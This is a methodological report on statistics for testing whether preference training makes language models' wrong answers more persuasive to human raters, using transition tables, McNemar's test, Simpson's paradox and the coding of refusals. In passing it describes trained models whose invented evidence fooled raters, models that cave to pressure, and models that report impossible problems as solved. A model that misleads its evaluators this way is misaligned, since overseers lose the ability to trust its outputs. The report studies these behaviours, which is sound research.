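| **Broken** | None are wrong | 30 of 50 (60.0%) |
| **All wrong answers** | 200 of 500 (40.0%) | 240 of 400 (60.0%) |

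Overall, f rises by 20 points, but it rises by only 11.4 on the 350 questions that both models get wrong. The other 8.6 points arise because raters had caught most of the errors that training fixed. Removing those 150 fixed errors from the initial model's wrong answers raises its f from 40% to 48.6%, even though no answer has become more convincing. The questions that only the trained model gets wrong could also have changed f, but they don't because raters approve 60% of those errors, the same rate as on the 350 shared questions.

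Kitagawa's split of the approval gain attributes 9 of the 15 points to the rise in f, but only about 5.1 of those 9 points come from raters approving wrong answers to the same questions more often. The other 3.9 or so come from the change in which questions have wrong answers.

### Following correctness and approval together

Adding the raters' verdicts gives four possible outcomes before training and four after it, or sixteen cells. The counts above leave some of the cells open, and this is one way to fill them:

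| Before ↓ / After → | Correct, approved | Correct, rejected | Wrong, approved | Wrong, rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, approved** | 325 | 35 | 25 | 15 | 400 |
| **Correct, rejected** | 65 | 25 | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| **Wrong, approved** | 25 | 5 | 130 | 40 | 200 |
| **Wrong, rejected** | 95 | 25 | 80 | 100 | 300 |
| **Total** | 510 | 90 | 240 | 160 | 1,000 |

The 95 questions that went from "wrong, rejected" to "correct, approved" are the improvement a developer hopes for. The 80 that went from "wrong, rejected" to "wrong, approved" each raise approval as much, but on these questions raters caught the initial model's mistake and missed the trained model's. The new answer may be more persuasive, the second rater may be more lenient, or the difference may be due to chance.

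The 25 questions that went from "correct, approved" to "wrong, approved" don't affect the approval rate. They may be the worst outcome for a regular user, who accepted a correct answer before training and now accepts a wrong one. The both-wrong set also excludes these questions, because their answers were correct before training.

Raters newly approved the answers to 245 questions. In 95 cases the model had fixed an error, in 65 the answer was correct both times, and in 85 the new answer was wrong. Raters also withdrew approval on 95 questions, so the net gain was 150. Undetected errors appeared on 110 questions and disappeared from 70, for a net rise of 40.

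### The both-wrong set as a principal stratum

Training affects which answers the model gets wrong, so an analyst who selects the trained model's wrong answers is selecting on a result of training. A difference between those answers and the initial model's wrong answers may come from that selection.

The standard way around this problem is principal stratification, which Frangakis and Rubin proposed in 2002. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that the analyst groups units by the pair of values the later variable would take with and without the treatment. The treatment can't change that pair, so the pair works like a characteristic each unit had from the start. A comparison within one group is then a causal effect for that group. In preference training, the unit is a question, the treatment is replacing the initial model with the trained one, and the later variable is correctness.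 The groups are the four cells of the correctness table, including the both-wrong set.

The classic example, described in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* (Rubin, 2006), is a trial of a drug's effect on quality of life in which some patients die before theirs can be measured. If the drug keeps some very ill patients alive, the survivors who took it may look worse off than those who didn't, even if it harmed nobody. The fair comparison is among patients who would survive with or without the drug. *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework* stresses that quality of life is undefined, rather than missing, for a patient who has died. Similarly, if a model answers a question correctly, the rate at which raters approve its wrong answer to that question is undefined.

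Medical researchers can't see which stratum a patient belongs to, because no patient goes through the trial under both treatments. Any assignment to a stratum depends on untestable assumptions, as *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects* explains. But a language model can answer every question both before and after training, so the analyst can look up which ones it got wrong both times.

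The restriction keeps topic and difficulty the same, but not always the error. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, each question had only one wrong choice, so two wrong answers to the same question made the same mistake and differed only in the argument for it. In the programming task, two wrong programs could contain different bugs, so a higher f could mean that the trained model presented its code more persuasively or that it made subtler mistakes.

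The both-wrong set also leaves out the broken questions. If raters had approved all 50 of the newly wrong answers instead of 30, undetected errors would have risen by 60 per 1,000 instead of 40, but the rise in the both-wrong set would still have been 11.4 points. The set also misses the benefit of the 150 fixed questions. It can show whether raters accept more wrong answers on questions that stay wrong, but estimating undetected errors in ordinary use requires all the questions.

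*Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* raises a related objection to principal strata in medicine, which is that an effect within a small stratum may be of little use for decisions. This objection matters more as models improve, because if the trained model gets 95% of questions right, the both-wrong set contains at most 5% of them. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), a study of models that give in to pressure and assert something false, draws the same distinction. It follows only questions that a model first answered correctly and then gave in on, and notes that results from such a set don't estimate the outcome for all eligible questions.

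### How large the selection effect is

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, give an exact formula for the effect of selecting on correctness. Their subject is reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before its answer, and no human raters are involved. They changed one intermediate value in an arithmetic problem and checked whether the model's answer changed to the new correct one. Let A be 1 if it did and 0 if not, and let C be 1 if the model had solved the original problem. (A is a single outcome here, not the approval rate.) The average of A among the solved problems, minus its average among all problems, is

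selection gap = E[AC]/P(C = 1) − E[A] = Cov(A, C)/P(C = 1).

The covariance, Cov(A, C), is positive if the two outcomes tend to occur together. For the model GLM-5.3, the answer changed correctly in 50.7% of all 1,000 problems but in 58.1% of those it had originally solved, a gap of 7.4 points with a 95% interval of 4.3 to 10.4. Three other models had gaps of 1.6 to 6.0 points, and only the largest of these was distinguishable from zero. Part of the reason is that models solve easier problems more often. Differences in the number of arithmetic operations account for about 43% of the GLM-5.3 gap, and the rest is unexplained. (Pooling easy and hard questions can even reverse a comparison, a problem discussed later.)

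The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any two yes-or-no variables. Take the initial model's 500 wrong answers in the running example. Let A mark the answers raters approved and C mark the questions the trained model also got wrong. Then E[AC] = 170/500 = 0.34, E[A] = 0.40 and P(C = 1) = 0.70, so the covariance is 0.34 − 0.28 = 0.06 and the gap is 0.06/0.70 = 0.086. These are the 8.6 points that came from the change in which questions were wrong. The gap would have been zero if raters had approved the errors that training later fixed as often as the errors that remained.

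Pan and Pan recommend avoiding selection where possible by measuring the outcome on every problem. This works for their outcome, which they can observe whether or not the model solved the original problem, but not for f, which is calculated only from wrong answers. The undetected-error share covers every question, so it needs no selection, but it mixes the model's accuracy with how persuasive its mistakes are.

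### Transitions that appear without any training

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Suppose the initial model has a 50% chance of getting each of 200 questions right. Between two runs of that model, about 50 questions would appear "broken" and about 50 "fixed". This randomness could account for all 50 broken questions in the running example.

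Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, estimate how many transitions come from guessing on multiple-choice tests. They assume that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the options. The share of questions that would break by chance is then

(1 − accuracy before) × (1 − accuracy after)/(number of options − 1).

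Chance would also fix the same share. For two random guessers on two-option questions, the formula gives 25%. For Wen and colleagues' two-option questions in general QA, where correctness was about 52% and then 50%, guessing alone would break 24% of the questions and fix another 24%. The real figures may be lower, because a model that makes the same mistake on every run isn't guessing randomly. Still, a single fixed or broken reading question is very weak evidence that the model learned or forgot something.

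Random sampling distorts the both-wrong comparison less. If the initial model answers a question correctly with probability p₀ and the trained model does so independently with probability p₁, the question enters the both-wrong set with probability (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁). This probability weights the question equally in both models' false-positive rates, so the comparison stays balanced, although another run would produce a somewhat different set of questions.

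The main remedy is to generate several answers per question. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, show what this gains for a single model's score. With n questions and m answers to each, the variance of the estimated accuracy is

[μ(1 − μ) − s²]/(nm) + s²/n,

where μ is the average probability of a correct answer and s² is the variance of that probability between questions. More answers per question shrink the first term but not the second, which only more questions can reduce. The paper generated 50 answers per question with four open models on four benchmarks. For most combinations, the best and worst single runs differed by 1 to 10 points. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the gap was 18.6 points. Independent sampling on 1,319 questions should produce a gap of only about 4 points, so something else probably varied between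 those runs.

Averaging over answers helps more when two models' scores are paired on the same questions, because the differences in difficulty then largely cancel. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang (2025) calculates the effect for HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 problems. Without pairing or averaging, two models' scores must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing alone lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. All of Wang's data concern correctness, so the gain for human verdicts could be smaller.

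Turning off the randomness is a less satisfactory solution. A model that always picks the most likely next token gives more repeatable answers, but they aren't the answers most users see. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.8% on a reasoning benchmark in this mode, compared with an average of 29.0% with random sampling. Pan and Pan also had to allow for some hosted models that returned different responses even at the least random setting.

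Having people rate several answers per question would also multiply the cost of rating. If answers can be checked automatically for correctness, a study can generate and check many of them cheaply, then have people rate only a sample. The sample should include correct answers, so that raters don't learn to expect mistakes.

Raters are also inconsistent. In the both-wrong set, they caught the initial model's error on 180 questions, then missed the trained model's error on 80 of those, or 44%. That figure is misleading on its own, because rating the same answers a second time would also turn some rejections into approvals. Only 40 questions moved the other way, from missed to caught, and this difference is the evidence of a change. A useful control is to run the initial model twice, have people rate both sets of answers, and build a transition table from those ratings, where any transitions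 are due to chance.

### Testing a paired change

McNemar's test applies the same reasoning. It uses only the questions on which the verdict changed, because, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) puts it, the pairs that agree "carry no information about a difference". If n₊ wrong answers in the both-wrong set gained approval and n₋ lost it, the test statistic is

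χ² = (|n₊ − n₋| − 1)²/(n₊ + n₋).

In the running example, the test statistic is (40 − 1)²/120 = 12.7, which gives a p-value of about 0.0004. The 95% margin around the 11.4-point rise is 6.0 points. It would have been 7.3 points if the analyst had treated the two sets of ratings as unrelated. The test can also cover every question. Undetected errors appeared on 110 questions and disappeared from 70, which gives a p-value of about 0.004.

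When few verdicts change, an exact version of the test is safer. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares two models' accuracy on Yiddish, treats each changed outcome as a coin toss and calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

Wen and colleagues' published false-positive rates limit the possible values of n₊ and n₋ but don't determine them. Assume again that the both-wrong set had 100 questions with one rating per answer. In task-specific QA, f rose from 41% to 65%, so raters rejected only 35 wrong answers after training. At most 35 answers can therefore have lost approval, and if 35 did, 59 gained it. That split is the least favorable to a real rise, and it still gives a p-value of about 0.02. The same calculation gives about 0.02 for general QA and 0.05 for programming. The two QA results are therefore statistically significant however the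 individual verdicts changed, while the programming result is borderline in the worst case.

A study that collects several answers to each question must combine them into one outcome per question before it can use McNemar's test. *DRBENCHER* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks, takes a majority vote over three runs. This is simple but changes what the study measures, because a model that answers a question correctly 40% of the time gets a correct majority only about 35% of the time. Averaging the runs for each question and testing the average difference before and after training avoids this distortion.

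McNemar's test also assumes that pairs are independent, but the same rater may have judged dozens of answers, so one unusually trusting rater can cause many of the changes. If nobody sees the same question twice, as in Wen and colleagues' study, each pair involves two raters, and a strict rater followed by a lenient one can produce a transition even when the two answers are identical. Random assignment makes this equally likely in both directions, but with only ten programming raters, a considerable imbalance could still arise by chance.

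To account for this, an analyst can use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing the data many times. *JudgmentBench* (2026) redraws the annotators, then the evaluations each one completed, and repeats this 2,000 times. For a transition table, the analyst should redraw questions as well as raters, keep both models' answers to a question together, and recompute the table each time. The analyst could instead use a regression with separate terms for item and rater, as *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) does for ratings of dialogues.

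Ignoring which rater gave each rating makes results look more certain than they are. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found higher p-values when the analysis tracked each rater's behavior across items. For one measure on a dataset of safety ratings, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found in simulations that some measures benefited more from adding items and others from adding raters.

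### Regressions behind a net gain

Researchers have compared responses to the same prompts before and after preference training since at least 2024, when Zhu, Liu and colleagues published *FlipGuard*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF, and with DPO, which learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They then counted "negative flips", the prompts on which the trained model's response was worse than the initial model's. On UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, the language model Llama 3 70B rated the trained model's response worse on 25.8% of prompts after PPO and 24.1% after DPO, and better on 32.1% and 37.6%, respectively. The gains therefore came with losses on many other prompts.

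A negative flip comes from a pairwise comparison, so it isn't necessarily an error by the ground truth. The count also depends heavily on the judge. For the same DPO model, the negative flip rate was 39.9% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 55.9% with a reward model. FlipGuard, the paper's remedy, pulls the model back toward its earlier behavior on examples where training has made it worse. With Llama 3 as the judge, it lowered the two rates to 22.5% and 20.6%, a much smaller difference than the one between judges.

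The paper's mathematics scores do use a ground truth. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 39.9% to 34.6% after PPO and to 5.5% after DPO, so preference training can also make a model less accurate. But these are net figures, so they don't show how many answers each method changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) report both the questions that go from wrong to correct, which they call "recovered", and those that go from correct to wrong, which they call "regressed". The net change is the number recovered minus the number regressed, and churn is the sum of the two. In the running example, 150 questions recovered and 50 regressed, so the net change is 100 and the churn is 200.

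Their experiments changed a model's instructions but not its training. In one test of general knowledge with 393 questions, 31 recovered and 23 regressed, for a net gain of 8 from 54 changes. By McNemar's exact test, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. On a test of legal reasoning, a net change of one question came from 13 changes for one model and 17 for another. In a privacy task, one model recovered 10 questions and regressed on none, which would rarely happen by chance (p = 0.002). High churn alone isn't evidence of harm, because random variation between runs adds to it.

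Some regressions come from the scoring. Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 models with their earlier versions and inspected individual answers. Some models that appeared to have forgotten facts had instead stopped following the required format, for instance by giving a number where the test expected the letter of an option. Before counting a question as broken, an analyst should read the answer to check that it is wrong.

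## Pooling results across question difficulty

Preference training rarely improves a model evenly. It may fix most mistakes on easy questions but few on hard ones, where raters are also more likely to miss a mistake. The false-positive rate, f, for the pooled questions can then rise even if raters catch a larger share of errors at every level of difficulty. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson.

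Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson’s Paradox*, illustrates it with 80 hypothetical patients, half of whom took a drug:

| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Men** | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| **Women** | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| **All** | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

The drug seems to help patients overall but to harm both men and women. Each overall recovery rate is an average of the rates for men and women, weighted by their shares of the group. Men recovered more often than women with or without the drug, and they made up three quarters of the patients who took it but only a quarter of those who didn't.

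### Approval on a fixed set of questions

Let w_d be the share of questions at difficulty level d, and A_d the approval rate at that level. The pooled approval rate is A = Σ w_d A_d. If both models answer the same questions, the weights stay the same, so

ΔA = Σ w_d ΔA_d.

The pooled change is a weighted average of the changes at each difficulty level, so it must lie between the smallest and largest of those changes. If approval rises at every level, pooled approval rises too. The same is true of the correctness rate, the undetected-error share and the evaluation error rate, because the denominator of each is the full set of questions.

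Pearl proves a causal version of this result, the "sure-thing" theorem. An action that makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup also makes it more likely overall, as long as the action doesn't change the relative sizes of the subgroups. Replacing the initial model with the trained one meets this condition because it doesn't change how many of the questions are hard.

Pooled approval can still fall when approval rises on both easy and hard questions, if the two models answer different mixes of them. Suppose approval rises from 80% to 85% on easy questions and from 50% to 55% on hard ones. If 40% of the initial model's questions were hard but 70% of the trained model's are, pooled approval falls from 68% to 64%. This could easily happen with ratings from everyday use, since people who trust a new model may bring it harder problems. Dropping some answers, such as refusals, can also change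 the mix.

Pooled odds ratios can mislead even when the set of questions is fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) notes that equal weights rule out a reversal but don't keep a pooled odds ratio within the range of the odds ratios for the separate groups. Suppose half the questions are easy, with approval rising from 80% to 90%, and half are hard, with approval rising from 20% to 36%. The odds of approval grow by a factor of 2.25 at both levels. Pooled approval rises from 50% to 63%, so the pooled odds grow by a factor of only 1.70.

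### Opposite changes behind a pooled gain

When approval or accuracy rises at some difficulty levels and falls at others, whether the pooled figure rises or falls depends on the mix of questions. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes simulations in which changing the mix of subjects in 1,000-question test sets could reverse which of two models scored higher. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) reports a similar result for methods that estimate how uncertain a language model is. For one pair of methods, a one-point reversal became possible after moving about 13% of the weight between two tasks in one part of the data, and about 17% in another.

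Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, found opposite changes after preference training. Their subject was social bias, and they measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions without any human raters. They used DPO to train three models to avoid gender bias, then tested them on other attributes with a benchmark called BBQ. Half of its questions give too little information for an answer, so the correct choice is "unknown" or similar. The other half give enough information to identify the right person. For questions about physical appearance, accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points:

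| Model | Too little information | Enough information | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral 7B** | −11.02 | +25.13 | +6.45 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | −14.34 | +20.25 | +2.98 |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | −2.41 | +8.75 | +3.18 |

The pooled gains hid a decline on questions where a model had only a stereotype to rely on. Training may have made the models more willing to name a person whether or not the text justified it. Averaging over attributes also hid the decline, because average accuracy on the questions with too little information rose by 2.8 to 3.7 points.

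Llama had a net loss of about 113 correct answers out of 788, too many to attribute to chance no matter how the individual answers changed. The evidence for Qwen is weaker because its decline was small and the paper's table of those results includes an impossible p-value of 1.611.

The findings of Paraschou and colleagues don't meet the usual definition of Simpson's paradox, although their paper describes them that way. The definition requires every subgroup to move in the opposite direction from the pooled result, and here results improved on one half of the questions. The pooled changes for Llama and Qwen are the averages of the changes in the two halves, apart from small discrepancies.

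For Mistral, the average would be 7.06 points instead of 6.45. The initial Mistral model gave no usable answer to 105 of the 1,576 questions, 74 of them in the half with enough information. The accuracy figures exclude all 105, so the two halves had slightly unequal weights before training. Counting the unusable answers as wrong would raise the pooled gain to about 11 points.

### How f can rise after falling at every level

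Training changes how many wrong answers there are at each level, so the weights behind the pooled f change too. Consider a new hypothetical set of 600 easy and 400 hard questions:

| Questions | Initial model's wrong answers approved | Trained model's wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| **600 easy** | 48 of 240 (20%) | 9 of 60 (15%) |
| **400 hard** | 210 of 300 (70%) | 182 of 280 (65%) |
| **All 1,000** | 258 of 540 (47.8%) | 191 of 340 (56.2%) |

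Raters caught a larger share of the errors at both difficulty levels, but f rose by 8.4 points overall. Hard questions accounted for 56% of the wrong answers before training and 82% after it, because training mostly fixed errors on easy questions. Applying Kitagawa's formula to f instead of approval gives +13.4 points for this shift and −5 points for the decrease in f within the levels.

The sure-thing theorem doesn't rule out this reversal, because training changed the relative sizes of the groups of errors. The share of all questions with undetected errors can't reverse in this way. It fell from 8% to 1.5% for easy questions, from 52.5% to 45.5% for hard ones, and from 25.8% to 19.1% overall.

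Early Covid-19 data showed the same pattern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a larger share of known cases ended in death in Italy than in China, but within every age group the share was higher in China. Italy's cases included more old people, much as the trained model's errors include more hard questions.

Pooling can also reverse the trend in the true-positive rate, t. If training leads the model to answer many more hard questions correctly, and raters approve correct answers to hard questions less often, t can fall overall even though it rises at each difficulty level. The share of approved answers that are wrong can mislead in the same way, because training also changes which answers are approved.

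Such reversals seem to be rare in arbitrary data. The encyclopedia cites simulations in which they occurred in at most about 3% of randomly generated tables. But preference training doesn't produce random tables, and it may well remove mainly the errors that are easy to catch.

### The table alone doesn't decide

Anyone claiming that training made wrong answers more persuasive should check each difficulty level separately. In the example, f fell at both levels, so the pooled rise is not evidence for the claim.

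The pooled figure matters to anyone who has to deal with errors on easy and hard questions alike, such as a company that relies on these raters to stop wrong answers. The raters now miss 56% of wrong answers, up from 48%. An undetected error affects the company's customers the same way whether it got through because it was persuasive or because the question was hard. But customers do benefit from the fall in the total number of undetected errors, which f doesn't measure.

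Pearl argues that the numbers in a table are never enough to decide whether to use the pooled or the separate results. The choice depends on the causal question and on how the third variable relates to the treatment. In the drug example, gender affects both who takes the drug and who recovers, and the drug can't change it, so the separate results for men and women are the right ones to use. But the same counts could come from grouping patients by high or low blood pressure after treatment, with a drug that works partly by lowering blood pressure. Comparing patients with equal blood pressure would then remove part of the drug's effect, so the pooled result would be the right one.

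Training cannot change a question's difficulty if the analyst sets it beforehand, so difficulty is like gender in this comparison. Answer length is more like blood pressure, because training can change it. If training makes answers longer and raters accept long answers more readily, comparing answers of equal length would leave out one of the ways training misleads raters.

Even at a single difficulty level, the two models get partly different questions wrong, so comparing them only on the questions both get wrong is still a useful check.

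### Choosing the difficulty levels

Human solve rates and question features that an analyst can record beforehand are both natural measures of difficulty. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) used features such as the number of carried digits in an addition and the number of letters in an anagram. They converted these to a score from 0 to 100, which is the percentage of average people they expected to fail the question.

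The language models they tested, which are now old, gave fewer correct answers as difficulty rose, and people checking the answers often overlooked errors on difficult questions. The reversal in the example depends on both tendencies. But the models also failed at some very simple questions, so how difficult people find a question doesn't fully predict whether a model will get it wrong.

Zhang and colleagues prefer to measure difficulty separately for each model, because a question that is easy for one can be hard for another. They use the model's share of correct answers in 50 attempts. This describes a single model well, but it needs care in a before-and-after comparison, especially if the analyst has only one attempt per question.

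Labeling questions as "hard" or "easy" from a single attempt by the initial model leads to regression to the mean, because results vary randomly between runs. Suppose the model has an even chance of getting each question right, and the analyst labels the ones it gets wrong "hard" and the rest "easy". On a second run with no training, its accuracy rises from 0% to about 50% on the "hard" questions and falls from 100% to about 50% on the "easy" ones. An analyst who wants to use the initial model's success rate to measure difficulty should estimate it from many attempts and then generate new answers for the comparison.

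Other models can also supply the difficulty labels. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) sorts each model's questions by how far the other three models in the study agreed, so a model's own mistakes don't determine how its questions are labeled. Asking a model to rate a question's difficulty works less well. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated exam tasks from 1 to 10 without solving them. Their ratings identified the very hardest tasks, but for the rest, the ratings barely tracked the models' own success.

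No single measure is likely to capture all of the difficulty. In Pan and Pan's arithmetic problems, variation in the number of operations accounted for about 43% of the selection gap. In the same data, variation in how far their change to the problem moved the correct answer accounted for about 27%.

### Standardizing to one mix of errors

An analyst who wants a single number can apply the same mix of errors to both models. If s_d is the chosen share of errors at level d, the standardized false-positive rate is

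f* = Σ s_d f_d.

In the difficulty example, three possible mixes give these results:

| Mix of errors | Initial model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| **As for the initial model (44% easy)** | 47.8% | 42.8% |
| **As for the trained model (18% easy)** | 61.2% | 56.2% |
| **Half easy, half hard** | 45.0% | 40.0% |

The fall is 5 points in every row because f fell by 5 points at both levels. If f changes by different amounts at the two levels, the result depends on the mix. Suppose f had risen from 20% to 30% on easy questions and fallen from 70% to 65% on hard ones. The standardized rate would rise by 1.7 points with the initial model's mix but fall by 2.4 points with the trained model's. A study should therefore choose the mix before seeing the results and also publish the rates for each level.

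Standardizing also removes only the differences that the levels capture. When Pan and Pan compared problems with the same number of operations, 4.2 points of their 7.4-point gap remained.

### The cost of thin levels

Splitting the data leaves fewer answers at each level, and a model that improves makes fewer errors to study. After training, the false-positive rate for easy questions is based on only 60 wrong answers. If we treat all the ratings as independent, the 5-point fall has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points on easy questions and about 8 on hard ones. Standardizing to the initial model's mix reduces the margin to about 6 points, which still doesn't exclude a small rise.

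The pooled rise of 8.4 points, by contrast, has a margin of error of about 7 points and would pass a conventional significance test. A researcher could report a significant rise in f and dismiss the falls at both levels as noise. But the test shows only that the pooled rate rose. It doesn't show whether the mix of errors changed or the errors became more persuasive.

Published studies have the same trouble with small groups. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, models adopted a suggested wrong answer in 6.6% of cases on easy English questions, with an interval of 5.0 to 8.3%. On hard questions the rate was 27.8%, with a much wider interval of 13.9 to 41.7%. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of medical questions, has 102 easy questions, 25 medium and only 23 hard, and treats its result for the hard group as exploratory.

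Two or three broad difficulty levels usually work better than ten narrow ones. If automatic checks can find wrong answers with little effort, a study can also generate answers to many more easy questions and have people rate the extra errors. The analyst must then reweight the ratings to match the original mix of levels before calculating any pooled rate.

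## Refusals, hedged answers and partly correct answers

So far, this report has counted every answer as either correct or wrong. Models also decline to answer, hedge, or get only part of a question right, and preference training can change how often they do so. How an analyst counts these responses can determine whether undetected errors seem to rise or fall.

### How the coding of refusals changes the result

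Take a new hypothetical set of 1,000 questions, all of which have an answer. Raters approve 80% of the correct answers from both models:

| | Initial model | Approved | Trained model | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 500 | 400 | 520 | 416 |
| **Wrong** | 450 | 180 | 280 | 140 |
| **Refusal** | 50 | 10 | 200 | 80 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 590 | 1,000 | 636 |

The trained model gives 170 fewer wrong answers, mainly because it declines more often. The same counts give different rates under four ways of coding the refusals:

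| Refusals are | Correctness rate | f | Undetected-error share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Left out** | 52.6% → 65.0% | 40.0% → 50.0% | 18.9% → 17.5% |
| **Counted as wrong** | 50.0% → 52.0% | 38.0% → 45.8% | 19.0% → 22.0% |
| **Counted as correct** | 55.0% → 72.0% | 40.0% → 50.0% | 18.0% → 14.0% |
| **A separate class** | 50.0% → 52.0% | 40.0% → 50.0% | 18.0% → 14.0% |

The false-positive rate, f, rises in every row, but the undetected-error share rises only if refusals count as wrong. In that case the 80 approved refusals are counted as undetected errors, although a refusal contains no false statement for anyone to rely on. The share of questions answered with an approved false statement fell from 18% to 14%.

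Leaving refusals out has a different drawback, because the rates then cover 950 questions for the initial model and only 800 for the trained model. Correctness seems to rise by 12 points, although the trained model gave only 20 more correct answers.

Even the rise in f from 40% to 50% doesn't show that wrong answers became more convincing. If raters had approved only 40 of the 170 wrong answers that disappeared, the remaining 280 would include 140 approved ones, as in the table. Refusals can remove easily caught errors from the count just as corrections can. A transition table therefore needs a row and a column for refusals, and the both-wrong set should exclude any question that either model declined.

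With refusals as a separate class, the approval formula gains a term:

A = ct + wf + hg,

where w is the share of wrong answers, h is the share of refusals and g is the share of refusals that raters approve. The approval gain of 4.6 points consists of 1.6 points from correct answers, −4.0 from wrong ones and 7.0 from refusals. Someone who counted refusals as wrong would report 1.6 points from correct answers and 3.0 from undetected errors.

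If raters can give three verdicts and answers fall into three categories, the table has nine cells instead of four. Zhou and colleagues warn that terms such as "false positive" don't carry over easily to a table like this. It is safer to name the cell, for example "wrong answer approved".

### What approving a refusal means

The approval rate for refusals, g, doesn't measure how often raters make mistakes, because "Is this answer correct?" doesn't clearly apply to "I don't know". Raters may say yes because they believe nobody could answer the original question or because they appreciate the honesty, and they may say no only because they wanted an answer.

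A study should ask raters whether the model gave an answer. If it did, they judge whether the answer is correct. If it didn't, they judge whether declining was reasonable. When the question has an answer, whether declining was reasonable depends partly on what the model would have said if it had answered, which an analyst can find out by telling it to guess.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with and without an instruction to make its best guess. Without the instruction, the model got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to 63.2%. With it, the model got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. If the instruction affected only the questions the model had been declining, fewer than one in ten of the extra guesses were right, so most of the refusals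 on this test had avoided an error.

### Four classes and some hard cases

These definitions cover most answers:

- **Correct:** The answer commits to the reference answer, with all the detail that the question asks for, and doesn't contradict it.
- **Partly correct:** What the answer says is true, but it leaves out something the question asks for or is too imprecise.
- **Wrong:** The answer commits to at least one claim that the reference contradicts.
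- **Declined:** The answer doesn't commit to anything.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses similar classes to grade answers to 6,000 factual questions. For a question that asks for the heating value of a type of coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, and "28.0" is wrong. A reply saying that the model isn't certain without checking a source counts as not attempted. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, still separates these four outcomes.

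Other graders handle incomplete answers differently. For example, a question may ask for a full date and the answer may give only the right month and year. *Cortex* (2026) marks an incomplete answer incorrect. *OpenHuEval* (2025), a test of knowledge about Hungary, counts an incomplete answer as not attempted if it contradicts nothing. Under the definitions above, the answer with only the month and year is partly correct. If preference training makes a model more cautious about details, the results will differ under these three rules.

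**Refusing to answer an unanswerable question** is correct, so a rater who approves the refusal has made no mistake. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on invented species names, with a prompt that allowed "NA" as a reply. The models replied "NA" in 66% of 11,399 attempts and assigned the nonexistent species to a group in 33.6%. The rate of false assignments ranged from 0.5% to 92% across models. Counting every refusal as wrong would give all 57 models a score of zero, because any group assigned to an invented species is also wrong.

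Some models recognize that a question has no answer but give one anyway. Such an answer is wrong because the solution it offers can't work. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) studies this behavior, and its tests included Claude Fable 5.1.

**A hedged right answer** is correct if it commits to one answer, as in "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1912". The grading instructions in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) also allow hedging if the response includes the full answer and doesn't contradict it. An answer that lists several possible years doesn't commit to any. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) treats such lists as not attempted, so that a model can't gain by naming every candidate.

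A wrong answer with a warning is still wrong, and the same grading instructions explicitly count it as wrong. But the warning is worth recording separately, because it may help the reader and models differ in how often they give one. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), the models pointed out a problem in 42% to 70% of their wrong answers to unanswerable questions. Counting those answers as refusals would remove 42% of one model's errors on these questions and 70% of another's.

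**A right choice backed by invented evidence** counts as correct in Wen and colleagues' reading task, where the label depends only on the choice. Both models tended to invent evidence, and raters found the trained model's inventions more convincing. A stricter rule would count such answers as wrong. Artificial Analysis uses a stricter rule in its version of a legal benchmark, where work that meets every other criterion gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination.

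Under the stricter rule, the raters in Wen and colleagues' data would unfairly get the blame for approving false evidence, even though they were only asked to decide which of two choices was correct. It would be better to label the choice and the evidence separately and ask raters about both.

Wen and colleagues count a program as wrong unless it passes every test, even if it passes 33 of 34. That program might count as correct or nearly correct under a less strict rule, so the result depends on how strict the grading is.

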